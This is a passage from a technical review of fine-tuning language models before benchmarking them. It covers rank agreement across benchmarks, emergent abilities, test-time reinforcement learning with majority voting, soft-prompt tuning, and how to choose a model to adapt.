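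Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rest of the variance may come from differences between families, such as architecture and the mix of training data. They note that the first component explains a larger share of the variance within four of the five families than in the whole pool. This is reasonable evidence for Qwen, which has 26 models, but weaker evidence for the smaller families, where having few models limits the number of components. The seven Yi models can have at most six, so the first would explain at least a sixth of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

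Even a small share of the variance can matter a lot to someone choosing a model. The first component's share, 86%, is high largely because the models vary widely in size, as is the average τ. Among the Yi models, which had similar compute, that share is only 67%. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, most comparisons may depend on the smaller components.

### Predicting ordinary text

A base model learns only to predict text, so how well it predicts is a natural measure of its quality. Researchers used to compare models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. They moved away from it because it seemed only weakly related to benchmark scores.

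Zhang and colleagues measured it in bits per byte, a version that allows for the different ways in which models split text into tokens. For a text of B bytes (a byte is about one letter of English),

bits per byte = −(1/B) × the sum of log₂ p over all tokens,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Pythia-410M needed 1.07 bits per byte on Wikipedia, which is equivalent to giving each letter a probability of about 48%.

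The researchers collected 3,366 Wikipedia articles, 6,001 questions from the StackExchange sites and 44,384 abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025. Every model in the study came out before then, so none could have memorised the texts. For the comparison after fine-tuning, the models first trained on 80% of each collection. Gemma models had to be left out because the evaluation program cuts long documents into pieces, and Gemma predicts badly when a piece lacks a special marker at its start. (Gemma-7B appeared to need 4.8 bits per byte on Wikipedia, over four times as many as the much smaller Pythia-410M.)

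| Rankings compared | τ as released | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One text collection with another | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Text collections with individual benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average over all texts with average over all benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Text prediction ranked the models consistently even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning brought the benchmark rankings closer to the text-prediction rankings. On WiC, a test of word meaning, τ with the ranking by Wikipedia text prediction rose from 0.20 to 0.71. On PIQA, where agreement was already high, it rose from 0.78 to 0.88. After fine-tuning, a ranking by text prediction agrees with a benchmark about as well as another benchmark does.

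### Whether fine-tuning creates the agreement

All 24 rankings might agree after fine-tuning because some models adapt more easily than others, whatever the dataset, and so do well on every benchmark. The scores would then measure how trainable a model is with LoRA rather than how good it was beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues compared how models ranked on perplexity before any fine-tuning with how they ranked on benchmarks after it. For base models, the average τ between the two rankings was 0.78. Fine-tuning cannot have produced the perplexity ranking, which was measured beforehand on text that contained no benchmark questions. Since the benchmark ranking is similar, it is unlikely to be just a side effect of fine-tuning.

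The test does not fully rule out the objection. Larger models predict text better and may also adapt better, so a pool of models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters could give a high τ whether the scores reflect how well models predict text or how well they adapt. Comparing only models of similar size would separate the two explanations, but the study does not report that result.

For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51. It was about 0.56 for Wikipedia and the scientific abstracts, and 0.40 for StackExchange. Zhang and colleagues expected a drop, because training on instructions tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity becomes a weaker measure of how good the model is. The low τ is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning creates the ranking, but the best argument that it doesn't covers only the base models.

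### Emergent abilities

If fine-tuned scores follow compute so closely, they should also be easier to predict from small models. This matters to the long-running debate about emergent abilities, which larger models have but small models show no sign of, so they can't be predicted by extrapolating from small models. On MMLU and GSM8K, two standard examples, models score at about chance up to a certain amount of pretraining compute, then improve quickly. Such jumps worry people who work on AI policy because a developer could train a larger model and be surprised by what it can do.

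Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning affects c_e, the compute at which scores rise above chance. They estimated c_e for the older models at several points during fine-tuning.

| Task examples seen | Threshold on MMLU (operations) | Threshold on GSM8K (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
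| 320,000 | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

On MMLU the threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. Over the same examples, the share of the variation in accuracy that compute explains (R²) rose from 0.63 to 0.95. On GSM8K the threshold fell by a factor of about 17, but the drop took five times as many examples.

An earlier explanation for the jump was the way researchers score answers. Accuracy gives no credit until the right option becomes the most likely one, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommended the Brier score, which gives partial credit. For each option, it squares the gap between the probability the model assigns and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75, and a perfect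 one scores 0. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score on MMLU, the jump remained.

Changing the question format had a larger effect. In cloze format, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag show no threshold within the range of models tested. With lettered options, scores on both stay near chance until about 10²² to 10²³ operations and then rise sharply, even when measured by the Brier score. Since the questions are the same, the sudden improvement with scale is mostly in the ability to handle lettered options. This removes much of the support for claims that knowledge itself emerges at a certain size, at least on these benchmarks.

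The result supports a narrower conclusion for GSM8K, where models don't have to learn to answer with a letter. A small model trained on 320,000 worked problems may have learned new mathematics, so its higher score doesn't prove that it already had the ability. On both benchmarks, fine-tuning lowered the size at which models began to score above chance, but the smallest models still scored at chance. The experiment does show that the size at which a model becomes able to do these tasks depends on how much it has trained for them.

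This suggests that one could forecast how larger models will perform on a task by fine-tuning a series of small models on it and extending the trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the forecast then applies to specialised models, which suits some purposes, such as safety work, better than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reached a similar conclusion about emergence without fine-tuning. They used the ordinary benchmark scores of many public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve. They could predict the rest of the curve using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B.

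### Model families at equal compute

Ruan and colleagues also proposed a simple account of how model families differ. Within a family f, a model's capability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its compute C:

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f.

Each model family has its own slope θ_f and starting level ν_f, which together describe how efficiently its developers turn compute into capability. The line fits well within most families, with an R² above 0.9 for the main measure of capability.

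Fine-tuning changes what those two family numbers mean. As released, every Pythia model scored at chance, so the family's slope looked like zero, and a developer might have concluded that making Pythia larger was pointless. After all three families were fine-tuned on the same data, Pythia followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in efficiency came from preparation for the test.

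The first-component scores from the study of 24 benchmarks show a similar pattern, though some differences remain. Pythia-6.9B scores just above Qwen1.5-1.8B, which had about twice its compute. But Gemma-7B leads Llama-3-8B, and that lead is hard to attribute to preparation because both models had the same fine-tuning on every benchmark. So families may well differ in efficiency, but by less than their published scores suggest.

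### Progress per unit of compute

The same adjustment makes the field's progress look smaller. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew two Pareto frontiers, lines that show the best accuracy any model has achieved with a given amount of compute or less. One line covers the models trained before November 2023, and the other covers all the models. They then measured the area between the lines. A large area means that newer models reach much higher accuracy with the same compute.

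| Benchmark | Area as released | Area after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The units have no meaning of their own, so the change is best read as a ratio. Fine-tuning removed about five sixths of the apparent progress on MMLU and four fifths on GSM8K.

This frontier measures efficiency, not the best performance available. Models also improved in those years because developers used more compute on them, and the frontier is designed to exclude those gains. Each line depends on the few best models at each level of compute, so one exceptional model can move it. The newest models in the comparison date from June 2024, so the result does not cover later advances, including models trained to reason at length before they answer.

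### One ability or several

Based on the component analysis, Zhang and colleagues suggest that one underlying factor dominates model potential, and that the extra components in ordinary benchmark scores may reflect uneven training on particular tasks. On this view, a model that scores well on mathematics and poorly on common sense has mostly been trained more on mathematics.

Ruan and colleagues interpret similar components as real abilities. They analysed the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families, testing the models as released on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. They called the second reasoning because it gives most weight to mathematics and code. Separating these abilities was useful for predicting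 how well models would act as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, because programming ability mattered most there.

The two studies used different models and benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues included HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and model families trained specially on code, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama. Zhang and colleagues used six general-purpose families and no programming benchmark, so a separate programming ability could hardly have shown up in their data, with or without fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the chosen models and benchmarks, and the warning applies to both papers.

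It is also unclear how to tell practice from ability. Training on code gave StarCoder practice for programming tests, but it also taught the model to program. Fine-tuning every model on programming problems would narrow StarCoder's lead, but the lost part would be just as useful to a programmer even if we called it "practice". The amount of fine-tuning still matters, because a lead that a few thousand examples can erase was probably not a deep difference in ability. The drop in the second component from 13% to 7% supports Zhang and colleagues on this point for the benchmarks they used.

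A dominant first factor also appears in the scores of models tested as released. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 such models and ten benchmarks. The paper attributes this to many current benchmarks measuring the same thing, which it considers a weakness of the benchmarks.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors largely reflect model size. On 19 reasoning tasks from BBH, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and it rose with the number of parameters. Kearns then fitted a different model, in which scores follow an S-shaped curve and size influences the underlying abilities. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with the curve and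 no size term gave almost the same result, so the split seems to come mostly from the curve. Principal component analysis assumes linear relationships, so the 86% figure might change under another assumption.

However, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8% when Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied a similar transformation to scores from a July 2026 leaderboard. That analysis covered 12 benchmarks and 96 recent model configurations (one model can appear with several reasoning settings). Few of the developers publish model sizes, so Zhu looked at release dates instead, and they accounted for about half the variation in the first factor.

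Zhu also ran a test that does not depend on how much variance a factor explains, hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks modelled on paid work, predictions from a single average score explained 77% of the variation, and predictions from three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, and it reversed with another prediction method that fitted the data less well. Even so, it shows that a dominant factor can coexist with other differences that help to predict scores. Nobody seems to have run this test on fine-tuned scores. The results would be directly relevant to the dispute, because if uneven practice causes the extra factors, they should stop improving predictions once every model has had the same practice.

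### Reasoning models and ability profiles

Models that reason at length before answering may not fit on a single scale. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed four benchmarks over time. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure is weak evidence because it is based on only four models.

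*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for separate abilities. It defines 18 scales in advance, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and several areas of knowledge, rather than extracting factors from scores. A language model then rated 16,108 test questions from 0 to 5 or more on how much of each ability they require. A model's level on a scale depends on how its success falls as questions require more of that ability, so it doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. A model at level 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that requires level 4, even if it has high levels on the knowledge scales.

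Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Reasoning and the ability to understand what other people know and want both improved markedly in models trained to work through long chains of thought. Two models with equal knowledge could therefore reason very differently. Zhang and colleagues' protocol would have trouble detecting this. Most of its benchmarks don't require written answers, so models can't reason in writing before answering, and none of their 61 models was trained to use long chains of thought.

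### Agreement and validity

Psychologists look for two signs that a test measures what it should. Its scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns illustrates discriminant validity with mathematics. If scores on one mathematics benchmark track scores on another no more closely than they track scores on a geography quiz, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

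Fine-tuning greatly improves the first sign but hardly improves the second. The fine-tuned GSM8K ranking agrees with the ranking from medical exam questions almost as well as with the one from MathQA, so it provides little information about mathematical ability in particular. Models of the same general level may differ little in mathematics, or the benchmark may fail to detect the difference.

The second possibility is serious because Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks either require abilities they are not supposed to test or have too few questions at some levels of difficulty to measure the ability they are named after. Twenty-four tests with short English questions and brief answers could agree because they all reward the same kind of reading. Krakauer makes the related point that a general factor summarising scores need not be a single mechanism that causes them. Such a factor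 could also arise because models have similar training data and later models tend to be better at everything.

Ranking the models by pretraining compute alone would reproduce most of their order after fine-tuning, but compute is not the same as skill at medicine or mathematics. To test whether a high score after fine-tuning reflects the skill a benchmark is named for, researchers would have to compare the scores with something outside the benchmarks, such as how well the fine-tuned models do the actual work.

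## Versions that need little or no training data

Many benchmarks have no training set. AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students whose problems often serve as a benchmark, has no official one. Neither does MIMIC-CDM, a test of clinical diagnosis, and making one would require doctors to label new cases. An official training set can also match the test poorly. MMLU tests knowledge, but its auxiliary training set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions.

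For reasoning tasks, evaluators can gather training examples from other sources, but the scores then depend on which source they use. Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel of the Technical University of Munich measured this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that Alibaba built for mathematics, on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. On MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, accuracy varied by more than 16 points between the copies. Scores on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, also varied widely.

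An experiment with one model can't show whether a dataset would change the ranking, because the dataset might lower every model's score equally. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* gives some reason to expect that the ranking would change. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues produced more than 1,000 fine-tuned models and found that some training sets helped with a given task whatever the base model, while the effect of others varied substantially between models. However, 1,000 training examples is very few. The 2024 recipe used 600 times as many for mathematics, and the source of the data may matter less once models approach saturation.

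### Training on one labelled question and a vote

Wang and Heckel propose using reinforcement learning without the training set. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Their method, test-time reinforcement-learning alignment, has two stages.

1. **One-question stage.** The model trains on a single question with a known answer. It writes 32 answers at a time, and each one earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For MATH500, the model repeats this 100 times.
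2. **Voting stage.** The model trains on the benchmark's test questions without seeing the correct answers. It writes 32 answers to each question, and the most common one takes the place of the answer key. For MATH500, this stage has 300 updates with four questions each, or between two and three passes through the benchmark.

The evaluator then scores the model on the test questions with the real answer key.

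The voting stage comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*. An answer earns 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group:

push = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

A positive push makes an answer more likely and a negative push makes it less likely. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 and the model writes eight answers.

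| The eight answers | Majority answer | Push on the majority answer | Push on the others | Rewards that the real key would also give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 9, 9, 15, 7 | 12 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 8 of 8 |
| 9, 9, 12, 15, 7, 20, 3, 4 | 9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | 5 of 8 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | – | 0 of 8 |

When the majority is right, the vote works as well as an answer key. When the majority is wrong but the model's answers are scattered, most rewards are still correct, because other wrong answers, like 15 and 7, also get a 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why voting helps on hard problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. However, mostly correct rewards can still reinforce a wrong answer. With the scattered answers in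 the table, five of the eight rewards are correct, but the only answer that becomes more likely is wrong.

Even so, voting can improve a model a great deal. The voting stage alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. A model can become more accurate than its original majority answers, because it votes again as it improves. In a run on another set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than that of its majority answers before training.

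Voting can also fail completely. When Wang and Heckel left out the one-question stage for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MIMIC-CDM, the model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its accuracy was 25%, as expected from giving a single diagnosis on a test that averages over four conditions. Voting cannot correct this, because once nearly every answer is "appendicitis", that answer wins every vote and almost nothing pushes the model away from it, as in the last row of the table. The one-question stage reduces this risk by starting with rewards based on a real answer.

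In the one-question stage, the model tends to overfit the single question it sees and stop improving on others. On MATH500, the one-question stage and voting each improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score. Voting helped more, and combining the two gave the highest score. The one-question stage is therefore essential for some unfamiliar tasks but helps only modestly when the model can already do the task fairly well.

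In practice, the method can need more than one label. For MIMIC-CDM, Wang and Heckel used four labelled cases, one for each condition. For MathQA, they used several copies of a single question with the options reordered, so that the model wouldn't learn to always choose the same letter. Their learning rates in the voting stage ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, depending on the benchmark and sometimes on the model family. Zuo and colleagues report that runs on AIME 2024 failed with unsuitable settings. Someone with a new benchmark would probably need a few dozen labelled questions just to find settings that work.

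The method still takes much less time than the 2024 recipe. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, direct evaluation took 19 minutes, test-time alignment took about two hours including scoring, and fine-tuning on the 2024 mathematics data took more than ten hours including scoring. It would save less time compared with the 2025 recipe.

### Results on rankings and clinical diagnosis

This method brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together in the Munich study. Wang and Heckel also checked that it doesn't disrupt rankings that already agree. GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, a benchmark of similar problems, ranked the models consistently with each other both before and after alignment.

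The MATH500 score varied by less than one point across three random choices of the single labelled question. Wang and Heckel contrast this with the 16-point variation from fine-tuning, but the comparison is uneven because the three questions came from the same benchmark, while the fine-tuning examples came from four different collections.

The method raised diagnostic accuracy on MIMIC-CDM, where ordinary fine-tuning is impractical. Each case contains a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and the model has to name the condition. Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% as released, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after alignment. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B reached about the same accuracy as human doctors in an earlier study.

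The comparison with doctors needs care because the models were trained on the test cases themselves, though without the diagnoses, and received all the information at once, along with diagnostic criteria. Wang and Heckel did not try MIMIC-CDM's harder version, in which the model must request examinations and tests one at a time. Still, the results show that a released model's low score can be a poor guide to how well it could do the task.

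### Reasoning models and their lost lead

Many developers have trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B further to improve its reasoning. According to the papers that introduced them, these variants outscore the base model by an average of 27.07 percentage points. When Wang and Heckel aligned all the models before testing them, this lead almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the variants. Results were similar for models with 1.5 billion parameters and across four mathematics benchmarks.

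The scores before alignment came from other papers, which did not all test models in the same way, but this probably explains only a small part of the change. Zuo and colleagues measured 46.7% for the base model on MATH500, while Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, measured 51.0%. Differences of about 4 points are too small to explain a 27-point lead.

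The same result holds less completely for a pair of Llama models. The table compares a base model with Oat-Zero-3B, a variant trained by reinforcement learning.

| | Base model | Oat-Zero-3B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, published scores | 0.6% | 50.0% | 49.4 points |
| MATH500, after alignment | 40.5% | 46.3% | 5.8 points |
| OlympiadBench, published scores | 0.1% | 14.7% | 14.6 points |
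| OlympiadBench, after alignment | 9.6% | 12.5% | 2.9 points |

The base model's published scores are close to zero, so they are almost useless for judging its mathematical ability. But Oat-Zero-3B still leads after alignment, solving nearly a third more OlympiadBench problems than the base model.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill also keeps a consistent advantage. DeepSeek made it by training smaller models on solutions written by its much stronger reasoning model, R1. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning in a way that persists after alignment. Their test may understate the advantage, because they limited answers on MATH500 and AIME to 3,072 tokens, while Zuo and colleagues allowed reasoning models up to 32,768.

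The experiments in *TTRL* support the idea that some leads survive. On MATH500, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained in this way scored 89.6%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.6%. After the voting stage, they scored 90.9% and 63.7%. The gap shrank by a third, to 27.2 points, though the DeepSeek model's longer token limit may account for some of it.

### Whether the lost lead was only familiarity

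Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains from further training reflect familiarity with the task and not better reasoning. But the variants' lead would also disappear if alignment improved the base model's reasoning. Alignment is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and in the voting stage alone the base model writes 300 × 4 × 32 = 38,400 answers. Developers made many of the variants with the same kind of training, so if it improves reasoning, alignment would have improved the base model's reasoning too.

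Choosing between them requires knowing what a base model learns from reinforcement learning. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. They rewarded the model only for the right answer in one version, and for any final answer that the scoring program could read, right or wrong, in another.

| Training | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
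|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| One problem, reward for any readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| One problem, reward for the right answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |

About four fifths of the gain on MATH500, and two thirds of the average gain, came without any reward for correct answers. This supports Wang and Heckel's argument, because most of the improvement did not depend on learning which answers were correct.

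An experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model also supports them. Putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt, without any training, raised its MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised it to 79.2%. The model must therefore already have had most of the ability that training seemed to add. The effect depends on the example, though. Four standard examples from Qwen's evaluation program raised the score only to 59.2%.

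Other results suggest that the smaller model learned more from reinforcement learning than how to present answers. The scoring program looks for a final answer in a box, so it could miss correct answers written elsewhere. The researchers had another language model look for the right answer anywhere in each of the untrained model's responses. It found the right answer in 35.8% of them, practically the same as the official score. Many of the failed responses never reached an answer, including one that just repeated the word "Highlight". Learning to finish a solution could count as familiarity with the task or as better reasoning, and the two are hard to separate here.

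Accuracy also kept rising after the format problem was mostly gone. After 60 training steps, 97.4% of responses had a boxed answer and 69.8% were correct. After 1,860 steps, slightly fewer had a boxed answer, but 74.0% were correct. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology. That improvement could come from a general habit, such as working step by step, but such a habit goes beyond the format of a single benchmark.

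The base model therefore probably already had the ability behind most of the 27-point lead. A smaller part may come from reasoning that both the variants and the base model gained through reinforcement learning. Aligning every model with rewards only for readable answers would be a cleaner test, because it would teach much less mathematics.

### Learning from test questions without answers

Training on test questions normally counts as contamination, but in the voting stage the evaluator does it deliberately, to every model and without the answers. Leaving out the answers is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Zuo and colleagues found that voting on MATH500 produced nearly the same improvement as reinforcement learning on the same questions with their real answers.

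Wang and Heckel tested for overfitting by splitting MATH500 into two halves of 250 questions, aligning 11 models on one half, and scoring them on both. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen half, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated, so the models had learned something that applied to new questions of the same kind. However, the voting stage in this test used one-fifth of the learning rate in the main MATH500 experiments, which makes overfitting less likely.

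Zuo and colleagues found that a model's gains also carried over to other benchmarks. Still, an evaluator can avoid the problem by aligning a model on one half of the questions, scoring it on the other, and then repeating with the halves swapped. This requires two alignment runs per model and works less well for small benchmarks such as AIME, which has only 30 questions a year.

A bigger problem is that the models no longer receive the same training, because each one makes its own answer key for the shared questions. A model that is usually right gives itself reliable rewards, while a weaker one may reinforce its mistakes. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

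The benefit also varies between model families. After training on their own votes, Ministral-8B-Instruct rose from 52.4% to 57.8% on MATH500 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, reversing their order. The new ranking may be the better one, since the Qwen model specialises in mathematics. But the scores alone don't show whether it is, because the change could also reflect how well each model learns from its own votes.

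Better sampling can only partly solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by sampling a limited number of answers from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Sampling more answers reduces the first kind, but the second generally stays hidden without outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) adds that voting can amplify noise when the majority is weak. Voting is also unsuitable for tasks such as programming, where two correct answers may look completely different.

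### Training ten vectors instead of the model

Some evaluators only want to remove differences in answer format. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing the model's weights. A language model converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. Soft-prompt tuning puts ten extra vectors in front of the question and trains only those. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per vector, that means training about 41,000 numbers, or 0.0006% of the model's size.

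The training takes about 80 steps and 640 examples. In a blog post for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, Erkan says this takes about a minute and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model. The examples come from the benchmark's training set, so the benchmark still needs to have a training set, but a small one is enough.

Erkan and colleagues deliberately kept the training this short so that a model could learn the format but hardly any new knowledge. To check whether this worked, they measured two things separately:

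- Knowledge accuracy is the share of questions for which the model has the right answer, whatever the format. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator checks which option the model finds most likely. For open questions, another language model looks for the right answer anywhere in the response.
- Format-following accuracy is the share of responses in the required format, whether or not the answer is right.

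During training, knowledge accuracy stayed flat while format-following accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%. Models learned to copy a lettered option within about 40 steps, but took about 80 to learn the format for open questions. On one GSM8K problem, a base model correctly calculated that a child had 16 seashells, but then repeated the question and gave wrong answers. With the soft prompt, it wrote 16 in the required format and stopped.

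The researchers tested seven models on seven datasets. They also asked whether base models with soft prompts rank in the same order as the finished models their developers later make from them. If they do, a developer could choose between base models without putting each one through the full later training. Soft prompts predicted the final rankings better than ordinary prompts with zero or three examples. The ordinary prompts were fairly easy to beat, since they often gave scores near zero, and the program then listed the tied models alphabetically.

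The flat knowledge accuracy is good evidence that soft prompts teach format and little else. It also means that they don't remove other differences in how models were prepared for the test. Older models needed at least tens of thousands of task examples to approach saturation, so a soft prompt trained on 640 examples is unlikely to make up for a model's lack of practice on the task.

### Teaching the format with a different benchmark

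Developers also want to test a model while its pretraining is still running. In *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) studied ten evenly spaced pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small model from Ai2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on 32,000 examples from SciQ and SWAG, a test of common sense, and then scored it on other multiple-choice benchmarks, which therefore need no training sets of their own. The table shows results for the final checkpoint.

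| Benchmark | Lettered options, no examples | Lettered options, three examples | Cloze format | Lettered options, after fine-tuning on SciQ and SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 24.7% | 24.4% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.9% | 21.8% | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| HellaSwag | 24.6% | 23.8% | 39.8% | 51.0% |
| Social-IQA | 33.6% | 34.0% | 41.0% | 53.7% |
| PIQA | 51.6% | 46.9% | 73.4% | 62.4% |

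Without fine-tuning, the model did no better than chance with lettered options, even after a trillion tokens of pretraining, and three solved examples did not help. Fine-tuning gave the best score on every benchmark except PIQA, where the cloze format was better. The cloze scores were not corrected for answer length, so they may understate what that format can do. On ARC-Easy and Social-IQA, the fine-tuned scores rose steadily across checkpoints, so a developer could use them to see whether pretraining was still improving the model. The other methods gave flat or noisy results on these two benchmarks.

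The choice of training data mattered here too. After fine-tuning on SciQ alone, the model scored 58.3% on ARC-Easy and 33.5% on HellaSwag. After SWAG alone, it scored 35.3% and 52.8%. SciQ and ARC-Easy both consist of science questions, while SWAG and HellaSwag both involve continuing a scene, so the model learned more than how to answer with a letter. Training on the mixture avoided the worst results. Accuracy was still rising at 50,000 SWAG examples, the most Bunn and colleagues tried, so their models had probably not reached saturation.

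### Choosing a method

An even lighter approach changes only the wording of the prompt. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) recommends finding the best prompt for each model before comparing them, as companies commonly do when they build products. Doing so can change which model ranks first. This approach requires no training, but the evaluator usually needs some labelled questions to compare prompts.

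| Method | What it changes | Data it needs | What it equalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on task data | The weights, or LoRA additions to them | About 1,000 to 600,000 labelled examples | Practice with the task and its format |
| Test-time reinforcement-learning alignment | The weights | One to four labelled questions in the published tests, and the test questions without answers | Format and much of the task practice, but less reliably for models that often vote for wrong answers |
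| Soft-prompt tuning | Ten vectors in front of the question | About 640 labelled examples from the benchmark | Answer format |
| Fine-tuning on other multiple-choice benchmarks | The weights | About 32,000 labelled questions from elsewhere | Use of lettered options, and some practice with similar subjects |
| Prompt optimisation | The wording of the prompt | Usually some labelled questions | How well the prompt suits each model |

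These methods can rank the same models differently. Suppose one model has learned some mathematics but was never trained on long calculations, while another was trained on them extensively. A soft prompt would fix the first model's answer format, but it would still score lower than the second. Test-time alignment might raise its score to the second model's level. The soft-prompt ranking is more useful to someone who wants to use the models as they are, while the test-time alignment ranking is more useful to someone who plans to train the chosen model further.

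## Where the protocol can be used and what its scores mean

A model that works well as released is not always the best one to train further. On NQ-Open, the set of search-engine questions, Zhang and colleagues ranked Pythia-12B about 23rd of their 61 models as released and Qwen2-7B about 40th. After fine-tuning, Pythia-12B fell to about 33rd and Qwen2-7B rose to about 10th. Pythia-12B was therefore the better of the two for giving short answers to such questions without further training, while Qwen2-7B was better for someone who planned to train the model on similar questions first.

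### Choosing a model to adapt

Suppose a hospital wants a small model to sort referral letters by urgency, and will fine-tune whichever model it picks on several thousand letters that its staff have already sorted. A model's high score before fine-tuning may only reflect training by its developer that the hospital's fine-tuning would supply anyway, so the score after fine-tuning is the better guide. Zhang and colleagues present this kind of choice as a main use of their method.

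The hospital could instead look for a benchmark close to its task and trust the ordinary scores. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why this often fails. Benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same skill rank released models differently. No benchmark matches an application exactly, so the buyer must assume that a ranking carries over to some extent. Companies also adapt models to varying degrees before using them. This last reason is the weakest, because many companies only write better prompts or add documents to them. For those companies, a score after fine-tuning may be as far from the performance they will see as the ordinary score is.

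A more direct approach is to fine-tune every candidate on the hospital's own letters and compare them on letters kept back for testing. This applies tune-before-test to the one task that matters to the hospital, so it doesn't depend on rankings carrying over from other tasks. The hospital could afford this for three or four small models but not for 60, so a public ranking is most useful for drawing up the shortlist. It helps less with the final choice if the remaining models are similar in size, because benchmarks often rank such models differently even after fine-tuning.

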